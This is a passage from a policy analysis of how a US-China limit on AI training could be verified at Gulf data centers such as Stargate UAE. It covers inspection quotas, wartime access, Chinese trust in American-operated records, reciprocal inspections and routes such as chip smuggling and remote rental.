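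In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the episode to AI. He argues that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation. He also warns that each increase in assurance may expose more secrets. This seems right, but a calculation can still show how much assurance a given number of visits would provide. If the UAE spread its campus over 40 sites and inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits a year would give each site a 17.5 percent chance of a visit, and three would give it 7.5 percent. If the campus stayed in one place, either number would allow several full counts a year.

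In 1963, inspections were meant to resolve ambiguous signals, so the number the West needed depended on how good its seismometers were. The same would be true of AI monitoring. If sensors at a Gulf site raised even ten unexplained alarms a day, no politically acceptable quota could cover them. Inspectors would have to resolve nearly all of them remotely, for instance by re-running the job that raised the alarm, and save visits for cases that still looked suspicious. A quota over several years would work better than an annual one, because suspicious cases might cluster in the months before a company released a new model.

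The INF negotiators agreed that each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Neither side could use more than half of a year's quota in any one basing country. A similar cap for each country might reassure the UAE that its data centers wouldn't get most of the inspections just because they were easier to reach than those in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

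Kennedy was also willing to accept limits on what inspectors could see on the way to a site, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. The 1987 agreement likewise let the basing country choose the route from the airport. The UAE would probably insist on such a clause because of the air base near Stargate UAE.

### Access during a war

None of these arrangements would have worked normally in the spring of 2026, when Iran was attacking the UAE. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting at Amazon's data centers. More than six months later, a facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Wall Street Journal story. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports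 that some customers permanently lost data. If an operator kept its verification records only on site, an attack could destroy them along with the chips.

Iran's nuclear sites show what can happen when inspectors lose access for a long time. Israel and the United States bombed several of the sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the IAEA return to them since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the four Western powers on the agency's board were complaining of a year and a half without "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's highly enriched uranium, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on their earlier measurements. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*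 (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the agency can no longer conclude that none of Iran's declared material has been diverted.

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment facility at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and that the attacks prevented the first inspection, which was due the next day. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the facility is. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring states to declare a data center's location when construction begins.

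The governments disagree about who is responsible for the loss of access. The Western powers say no technical obstacle remains and that Iran is stonewalling. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran rejects unlimited inspections while military threats continue, and that its ambassador argues that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor. An AI agreement that didn't specify when inspections could stop and when they had to resume would invite the same dispute.

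The UAE would be in a different position from Iran, because the state attacking it probably wouldn't be the one sending inspectors. The UAE might be willing to admit inspectors, but they might be unable to fly in, or their employer might think the site too dangerous. It could also have honest reasons to hide things. After an attack, it might want to move chips to a safer place without publishing the address, and an inspector's report on the damage would help Iran choose its next target.

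A gap in monitoring could be more serious for computing than for uranium. Inspectors who return after a year can still look for the uranium and weigh it, but a finished calculation leaves no trace if the operator has deleted the records. In one month without monitoring, the first phase of Stargate UAE could carry out about 650 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each, or a single run of 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

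To prepare for this, the parties could have sensors send hashes of their readings abroad every few minutes. The hashes could later show whether the readings had been altered, without revealing them, but the readings themselves would also need a protected backup. If the sensors stopped for longer than an agreed period, the agreement could require the operator to disconnect the fast links between groups of chips. The site could then still serve users but could not do large training runs efficiently. Customers who needed more could move their work to other countries, as the UAE allowed some organizations to do with their data after the attacks on Amazon. The UAE might refuse to accept automatic limits on computers that its armed forces were using, which is another reason to keep military work in a separate hall.

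After the fighting, inspectors would have to count all the chips again instead of relying on a sample. They would also need evidence for every chip that the operator reported as destroyed. If 5 percent of the first phase's chips were reported as destroyed but still worked, those 5,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. Under the INF Treaty, if an accident destroyed a missile, the other side could inspect the accident site. An agreement on AI could similarly require a data center operator to keep the wreckage until inspectors had matched the remains to the registry. Chips that the operator couldn't account for would stay on the UAE's list as missing.

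## Would China trust monitoring at data centers run by American companies?

American companies would supply most of the evidence about what the chips at Stargate UAE had done. If China believed very little of that evidence, it would have no reason to limit its own training in return, however good the monitoring was.

### Why China might believe the records

Operators of large Gulf sites will probably keep many of the records an inspector would want, because US export rules give them reasons to. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Commerce Department expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review. Nvidia announced on November 30 that some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI will also have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies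 what chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, about as many as Stargate UAE's first phase should hold.

The location may also help. Chinese inspectors would need Washington's permission to enter the United States and visit a data center in Texas, but the UAE issues the visas for Abu Dhabi and has good relations with both powers. It hosts American troops, trades heavily with China and in 2024 joined the BRICS group, to which China belongs. Washington would still have to approve what the inspectors saw of American technology, but it might find that easier to accept abroad. If OpenAI used the same racks and networks in both places, inspectors who had studied the Abu Dhabi site could also better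 judge the records from Texas.

American law gives China another reason for some confidence in the monitoring. A company that gave inspectors false records could face prosecution, and its employees might reveal the fraud. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who expect China to cheat on any AI agreement, claim that Chinese leaders already count on American companies to mostly obey the rules. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about what Chinese leaders believe, Beijing should find American records fairly credible.

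### Why it might not

The threat of prosecution deters a company from cheating on its own initiative, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the US government wants the company to cheat, which is the case China would worry about most. Oracle and OpenAI have both held contracts with the US military. A secret training run for the Pentagon in Abu Dhabi might violate the agreement without breaking any law that an American prosecutor would enforce.

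The UAE would not be a neutral witness either. It needs the Commerce Department's permission for advanced chips and American help against Iranian missiles. Emirati officials would risk both by contradicting an American operator's report. They may also know too little to contradict it, since an electricity meter shows how heavily the chips are being used but not what they are computing.

Beijing would also struggle to tell an honest record from a falsified one. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs in a month, including one prohibited training run, and labels it as inference before giving inspectors a hash of the log. Inspectors could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the log since then, but not that the operator had labeled the jobs correctly.

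A simple calculation shows how much a clean result should reassure China. Let *p* be the chance of cheating that China assumes beforehand, and *m* the chance that a cheating operator would still get a clean result. If an honest operator always gets a clean result, Bayes' rule gives:

- Chance of cheating after a clean result = *p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that China starts with a 30 percent suspicion.

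| Evidence | *m* | China's suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| A log that the operator can edit freely | 1 | 30% |
| Sensors that miss 10% of cheating, and that China trusts | 0.1 | 4% |
| The same sensors, if China sees an even chance that the Americans rigged them | 0.55 | 19% |

The log that can be freely edited has no effect. The sensors are equally accurate in the last two rows, but they lose most of their value when China distrusts whoever built them. More accurate sensors would therefore do little to support an agreement unless China could also check the equipment.

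### The same data for Washington, Abu Dhabi and Beijing

Companies and regulators designed the existing records for American purposes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries. It was not designed to detect an American company training a large model in Abu Dhabi.

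| Record | What Washington learns | What Abu Dhabi learns | What Beijing learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and location | Nobody has smuggled the chips to China | How many chips are on its territory | How many chips the Americans admit to |
| Customers' ownership | No restricted company is renting too much computing | Who the tenants are, if the operator shares the list | That Chinese companies are shut out |
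| Job logs | What Emirati and other customers do | Whether tenants follow local law | Nothing reliable about American use, without an independent check |

A record that satisfies the US or Emirati government can therefore be almost useless to China. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia's new requirement also focuses on foreign operators, covering specialized AI cloud companies from outside the United States. It could apply to the Dutch company Nebius at Oxagon but would not apply to Oracle at Stargate UAE. An agreement could extend the same tool to American operators fairly cheaply, but the results would still come from an American chip company that cooperates closely with the US government.

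### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a device. Washington had restricted the H20's sale in April, then promised in July to allow it again. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature.

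Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese commentators were not satisfied. One, Wang Xinxi, argued that Nvidia's chips contain private areas with encrypted data, which would make a backdoor technically possible. Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs* also describes a claim that someone could add malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing, and that a Chinese buyer would struggle to find it. An account with reported links to China's state broadcaster then alleged that hardware backdoors could shut the H20 down remotely, according to Dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

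These were claims about what might be possible. As reported, the regulator's statement relied on American politicians and experts and did not describe a test that had found a backdoor in an H20. China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases, since fewer Nvidia chips meant more demand for Huawei's. Mint's *US Select Committee alleges Nvidia's AI tech is ‘powering Chinese military’* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese customs officials went on to block shipments of the faster H200 in January 2026, weeks after President Trump approved its sale.

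Meanwhile, Chinese institutions kept using Nvidia's chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips reached blacklisted Chinese university* reports that Reuters found 26 records of Chinese universities buying or renting restricted Nvidia computing through domestic suppliers. One buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which conducts military research, bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026.

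This suggests that Chinese fear of backdoors is selective, but it doesn't show that China would trust Nvidia's chips to report accurately what they have computed. A university can keep a suspicious chip off the internet and still get useful work from it. An inspector has no equivalent precaution, because the inspection depends entirely on the chip's report being accurate. China would also find it politically awkward to accept Nvidia's location checks in Abu Dhabi after complaining about the same technology at home. It might even cite the November 2026 announcement as proof that its complaint was justified, although Fleet Intelligence is an openly announced tool rather than a hidden function.

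### UNSCOM in Iraq

Monitoring equipment has been used for a hidden purpose before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, and the United States also supplied spy planes and technical equipment. UNSCOM's achievements included destroying tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

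UNSCOM monitored some Iraqi sites remotely, using cameras that sent pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment in this system to intercept Iraqi military communications, and had not told UNSCOM. In a separate operation, UNSCOM itself eavesdropped on Iraqi security units to learn how they concealed weapons, and American intelligence gradually took control of that work.

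UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The revelations came after that and made it much harder for the inspectors to return. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. UNMOVIC first entered Iraq in November 2002.

The Iraqi relay stations resemble the sensors that an AI agreement might put on racks at Stargate UAE. China would fear that American-built sensors failed to record American training runs. Oracle would fear that Chinese-built sensors copied its customers' data. The UAE could fear both countries' equipment, especially at a site so close to an air base.

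The precedent is limited because Iraq had lost a war, accepted inspections under pressure and was hiding weapons, which gave the United States unusually strong reasons to listen in. The UAE would be a willing host. But UNSCOM's multinational makeup and UN mandate did not prevent the abuse, so an AI agreement would need rules on who could supply equipment and where the data could go, as well as inspectors from many countries.

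### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

China's official proposals on AI deal much more with who should make the rules than with how to check compliance. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for respect for national sovereignty and an equal right for all countries to develop AI. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The 2023 initiative and the action plan that China published alongside Li's proposal both favor testing AI systems for risks, but neither sets a limit on training or offers inspectors access to data centers.

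In September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in a statement from Venice that called for research on verification methods. These methods would let states check the safety claims of AI developers, and potentially those of other states. The statement did not offer to open Chinese data centers to monitoring, and the signatories did not speak for their government.

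Chinese officials have been much clearer about American authority over data centers in third countries. After the November 2026 rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry complained of interference in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures. Neither statement mentions the Gulf or inspections. But if it rejects American jurisdiction over computing abroad, China will find it harder to argue that Washington is responsible for the chips in Abu Dhabi. It may prefer the UAE to grant access in its own name.

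A deeper obstacle is China's suspicion of limits proposed by a stronger rival. *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. It adds that some in China see requests to share safety data as a trick to obtain Chinese technology. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media described the proposal as a ploy to delay China's AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The same article puts China's access to computing power at about one-seventh of America's.

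That gap could also make China want more information. Daley considers an agreement that would require both countries to declare large training runs in advance but not to limit them. He notes that the country that is behind might welcome such warnings, while a leader expecting a lasting advantage would have little reason to give them. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina favors roughly this kind of cooperation, with incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security matters. That argument could easily become an objection to inspecting commercial data centers.

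The Chinese position may be changing. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at AI talks with China in 2024, says that the Chinese side then sought geopolitical advantage and did not take the risks seriously. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he adds that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak somewhat more openly about safety. Even so, given the H20 dispute and China's complaints about American jurisdiction, Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American operator's records without some check of its own.

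### The doubts of arms-control negotiators

Arms control negotiators are also pessimistic. In 2026, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the American consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". On Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, Jeremie Harris gave two reasons of his own for the same view. He said that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty, which he considers a non-starter, and that nobody has the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped.

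The brothers think an AI system may eventually cause a disaster that kills many people, and they expect Trump would then negotiate a deal directly with Xi. They want enforcement tools ready before that happens. In the Hindustan Times article, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, also says that concrete steps between the two countries might require an accident or crisis.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months. These were a hotline agreement and the 1963 test ban, which required no inspections. A crisis may therefore produce an agreement quickly without making either side more willing to allow inspections. If leaders had to reach an AI deal within weeks, they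 could use only the monitoring equipment that already existed, which is a good reason to test some in the Gulf beforehand.

Jeremie Harris worries about whether Washington could verify what China does. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also asks how Beijing would know that an American lab had not continued in secret. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the better choice. This is a more realistic standard for a Gulf site. In the calculation above, even the suspect sensors lowered China's estimate from 30 to 19 percent, and Beijing would have to decide whether that was low enough to justify restraint.

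### Four ways to make the evidence more credible

The designs below could be combined, but each would expose something that a company or government would rather keep secret.

| Design | What China would gain | Main weakness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-Chinese teams | Its own experts in the building | Access could end whenever relations worsened | Chinese experts would see the site's layout and hardware |
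| Inspectors from third states | Witnesses who work for neither rival | Few countries have the expertise, and many of those are US allies | Another group of people would learn the operator's secrets |
| Equipment that both sides build or check | Sensors it could take apart | Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet | Each side would learn how the other detects cheating, and how to avoid it |
| Reciprocal access to sites abroad | An equal exchange | Data centers at home stay closed | Both sides' customers would be exposed, including Chinese users of American chips |

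Rivals with little trust have inspected each other before. The United States and Russia had completed 328 on-site inspections under New START, their nuclear arms treaty, by March 2022, according to McFaul's *The Tragic End of the New START Treaty*. But the pandemic halted the visits in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. A joint American and Chinese team in Abu Dhabi would be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan.

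China would also have to decide who to send as inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in AI risk, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Inspectors without clear authority at home might report a finding that their own government then ignored. The paper also describes the American evaluation process as voluntary, contested and incomplete.

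The two countries could start with a joint experiment rather than an inspection. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of each other's underground nuclear tests, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. This helped their governments agree in 1990 on how to verify the 150-kiloton limit they had signed in 1974. *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) proposes a new joint experiment on nuclear testing, perhaps with China.

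An AI version could be fairly small. An operator in Abu Dhabi could run a secret mixture of training and inference on eight servers, using a public model and public data, while American and Chinese teams tried to tell the two apart with their own sensors. With eight H200 chips each, the servers could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in under two days. The United States already allows some sales of H200s to China, so the Chinese team would learn little from the hardware. Both governments would learn whether the methods worked and how easily an operator could defeat them, though the experiment wouldn't verify anything about Stargate UAE.

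**Third-state inspectors** from countries such as Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore could examine the records and tell both governments only whether the site had complied. This would suit China's stated preference for including more countries, and it would keep Chinese engineers away from American hardware. The inspectors should follow UNMOVIC's example and work for the agreement's secretariat, not their home governments. China would still have to trust them, because a yes-or-no finding is even harder to check than an operator's log. Letting China choose some of the inspectors would help, although the United States would then want the same right.

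Baker and colleagues propose using monitoring devices that are separate from the AI chips and have been vetted by both sides. These devices would reduce the need to trust Nvidia, since they could have simple designs and come from another manufacturer. However, checking that a finished device matches its design is an open research problem.

One approach is to make more sensors than the site needs and let China choose some at random to take apart. Suppose Stargate UAE's first phase had a sensor on each of its 1,400 racks. To hide a run of 10^26 FLOP over three months, the operator would need about 5,000 chips, or 70 racks, so it would have to rig 5 percent of the sensors. If China dismantled 60 sensors and could recognize a rigged one, it would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Under a much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP, a single rack could exceed it in about two months, and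 the same test would almost always miss one rigged sensor. Random dismantling therefore makes sense only with a fairly high cap. It also has to continue after installation, because someone could replace a good sensor with a rigged one.

Access could be reciprocal, with Chinese inspectors visiting American-operated sites in the Gulf and American inspectors visiting sites abroad that Chinese companies run or rent. The obvious counterpart is Johor in Malaysia, where Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data center capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Malaysia would need to consent, much as the basing countries did in 1987.

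The exchange would be less equal than it looks. American officials regard Chinese use of advanced Nvidia chips in Johor as a loophole, so China would suspect that the inspectors were collecting evidence for export enforcement. The parties could forbid using the findings that way, but Congress might object. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the November rule gives data centers abroad that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licenses. If the licenses don't come, Chinese customers may have to leave, and there would soon be less to inspect.

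Another exchange might be possible within the Gulf, where Huawei has a cloud data center region in Riyadh and Alibaba runs cloud data centers in Dubai. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia admitted American and Chinese inspectors under one set of rules, neither country could say that the host had singled it out. The Chinese sites are probably far smaller than Stargate UAE, however, so the United States would be giving up more. Even with full access to every site outside the United States, China would not know whether American companies were doing the same training in Texas, with no Chinese inspectors in the country.

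## Could Gulf data centers become a way around a training limit or pause?

A developer that could not legally complete a training run at home might try to do it in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The table lists six ways this could happen, along with a rule that would block each one and the verification task most likely to detect it.

| Route | Rule that would close it | Task that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
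| The host state stays outside the agreement | Members sell it no chips, and their companies may not train there | Finding the sites, mainly by national technical means |
| A company from a member state trains in the Gulf | The cap follows the company wherever it trains | Workload verification at the site |
| A foreign customer rents chips remotely | Operators identify their customers and record the FLOP in each run | Workload verification, with customer records |
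| Someone re-exports the chips | Every transfer needs approval and a registry entry | Counting chips against the inventory |
| A developer splits one run among several sites | The cap covers the whole run, and linked sites count as one | Workload verification at every site, and searches for undeclared ones |
| Companies move capacity before the rules take effect | The inventory uses an early baseline date | Counting chips, with satellite images of construction |

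### How many chips does a prohibited run need?

Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 5 × 10^15 operations per second in an 8-bit number format. Large training runs rarely get more than half of a chip's peak speed. At 40 percent, each chip performs about 2 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second, and the length of a run is:

- Time in seconds = size of the run in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 2 × 10^15)

| GB300 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
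|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (one rack) | 80 days | 22 years | 110 years |
| 1,000 (1% of Stargate UAE's first phase) | 6 days | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 58 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 (the whole first phase) | 83 minutes | 6 days | 29 days |

The last column is the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025, which was for xAI's Grok 4.

The cap therefore determines how small a diversion inspectors must be able to detect. A violator willing to wait six months could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP with only 32 chips, or 0.03 percent of the first phase. Breaking a cap of 10^26 would take about 3,200 chips, and breaking one of 5 × 10^26 would take about 16,000. If inspectors tried to locate a random sample of 300 registered chips, they would have a 9 percent chance of finding at least one missing if 32 had been diverted, but would almost certainly do so if 3,200 had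 been.

A small diversion would also achieve less. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much training compute as the 10^24 FLOP cap allows, and anyone can download it, so a single secret run just above the cap would add little to what is already available. Small diversions would matter more if training methods kept improving. At the historical rate of about threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run in four years would achieve as much as a run roughly 80 times larger today. A high cap keeps small diversions unimportant for longer, but it also allows much larger runs in the open.

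### A host state outside the agreement

If the UAE or Saudi Arabia did not join an agreement to limit or pause training, training there would not break any rule that applied to the host country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

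The UAE has already trained a model above the proposed cap. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center, released Falcon 180B in 2023. The institute trained the model, which has 180 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute rented the computing from Amazon, so it did not need a large data center in the UAE.

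Members could find the big Gulf sites without the host's help but could not inspect them. Scher and colleagues propose that members first offer incentives, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort disrupt the AI development itself. American export policy offers a milder model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower export status.

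These threats would be less effective against a state that already had enough chips. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to receive advanced chips without a license, according to Mondaq. If countries agreed to a pause in 2028, these agencies might already have a large stock.

### An American company that trains abroad

A cap that applied only to training on a member's territory would let an American company do training runs in Abu Dhabi that would be illegal in Texas. The obvious remedy is to bind the company itself, along with its subsidiaries and joint ventures. American law does not do this today. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on American companies that run data centers abroad, but it is unclear whether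 these restrictions will become policy.

Even with such a law, inspectors would need to check what the company's chips were doing. The host state would have to admit the inspectors, and the American government would have to want them to find any violation.

The agreement could also forbid members' companies to use or sell any model trained above the cap, wherever the training took place. The ban would remove much of the commercial reason to train in a non-member state, but it would be less effective against a government that wanted the model for secret military work.

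### Renting computing from abroad

Chinese companies have shown how renting chips can get around a limit on buying them. American rules barred them from buying the most advanced chips, but until November 2026 it appeared legal for them to rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips while demand in China fell. The Commerce Department now says its October 2023 rule had prohibited such rentals all along.

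Nobody knows how much computing Chinese companies rent, because cloud providers don't publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound looks far too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing available to China's AI industry, including what it rents from Western clouds, at 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on chip supply, or 2.8 million based on a rough count of workloads. Even the lower bound for rented computing would be more than two and a half times the first phase of Stargate UAE.

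The evidence for the Gulf is much thinner than for Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* from January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that Chinese companies had gained access to chips in data centers in many Middle Eastern countries, as well as in Brazil and Malaysia. He did not name a Gulf site or tenant. He also said that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle. Oracle is a planned operator of Stargate UAE, but his remark does not show that Oracle would rent capacity there to ByteDance.

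The November 2026 rule's threshold for Chinese customers, about 750 H100s, is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At GB300 speed, 330 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^26. An agreement with a low training cap would therefore need a much stricter reporting threshold than the American one.

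The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. Someone would have to check a customer's workloads to confirm that it used the chips for nothing else. An agreement that exempted inference would create the same problem for most of the computing in the Gulf.

Data center operators may not know who their real users are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that suppliers and operators may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. Governments can collect some information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A similar rule in the UAE would help in compiling an inventory but would not identify a tenant who rented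 through an intermediary.

### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on re-export comes from attempts to enforce American controls on China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, more than in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

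An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, was much lower. It covered only 2024 and ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because the data are poor and include sellers' claims about how many chips they had in stock.

Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Differences in how customs offices record goods can also produce such gaps, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. An agreement's secretariat could make the same comparison for UAE exports at almost no cost.

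The United States brought several large cases in 2026. In March, prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that they allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers through a Southeast Asian company and diverted more than $510 million worth to China. Super Micro said the alleged conduct violated its policies. One defendant, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Another, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

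Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. American officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data center space for so many servers. Nvidia replied that a startup's plans to grow in a friendly country were an opportunity for America, not a warning sign.

The indictment also describes how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, but prosecutors say these were nonworking dummies and the real servers were already in China. That December, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Inspectors in Abu Dhabi could be fooled the same way if they only counted boxes and checked labels. Requiring each chip to sign a random number with its internal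 key would at least expose nonworking dummies.

In October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one of his orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that order could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan had charged nine people, alleging that 74 servers with B300 chips had reached China. Those servers could complete the same run in about ten days. Neither shipment would matter much by itself under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because reaching the cap would take the H100s almost 19 years and the B300s more than two and a half.

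### Allegations about Gulf companies

None of the routes in the five American prosecutions that EconoTimes describes runs through the Gulf. In November, the Commerce Department singled out five countries for a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. When the department eased controls on the UAE in July, it praised the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but it was also rewarding an ally. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the UAE with a key role in advancing American interests during the strikes on Iran.

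The best-known allegation concerns G42. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 and related companies because of their alleged ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies. G42 denied these connections and has since cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. The dispute was about G42's business relationships and did not establish that restricted chips had left the UAE.

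The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that Gulf hosts would prevent re-export. The first large American approvals for G42 and Humain came in November 2025, so until recently the region had few advanced chips to divert. Dubai is also a major re-export hub, and the United States has sanctioned many companies there for supplying Iran and Russia.

Stargate UAE would be a poor place to steal chips from. Its servers are going to known buildings run by a few well-known operators, whereas OBON allegedly bought thousands of servers without having anywhere to put them. Smaller resellers and data centers in the Gulf are a greater risk. The license requirement still applies to most of those in the UAE, because the July exemption covers only government agencies and approved companies.

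### Splitting a run among sites

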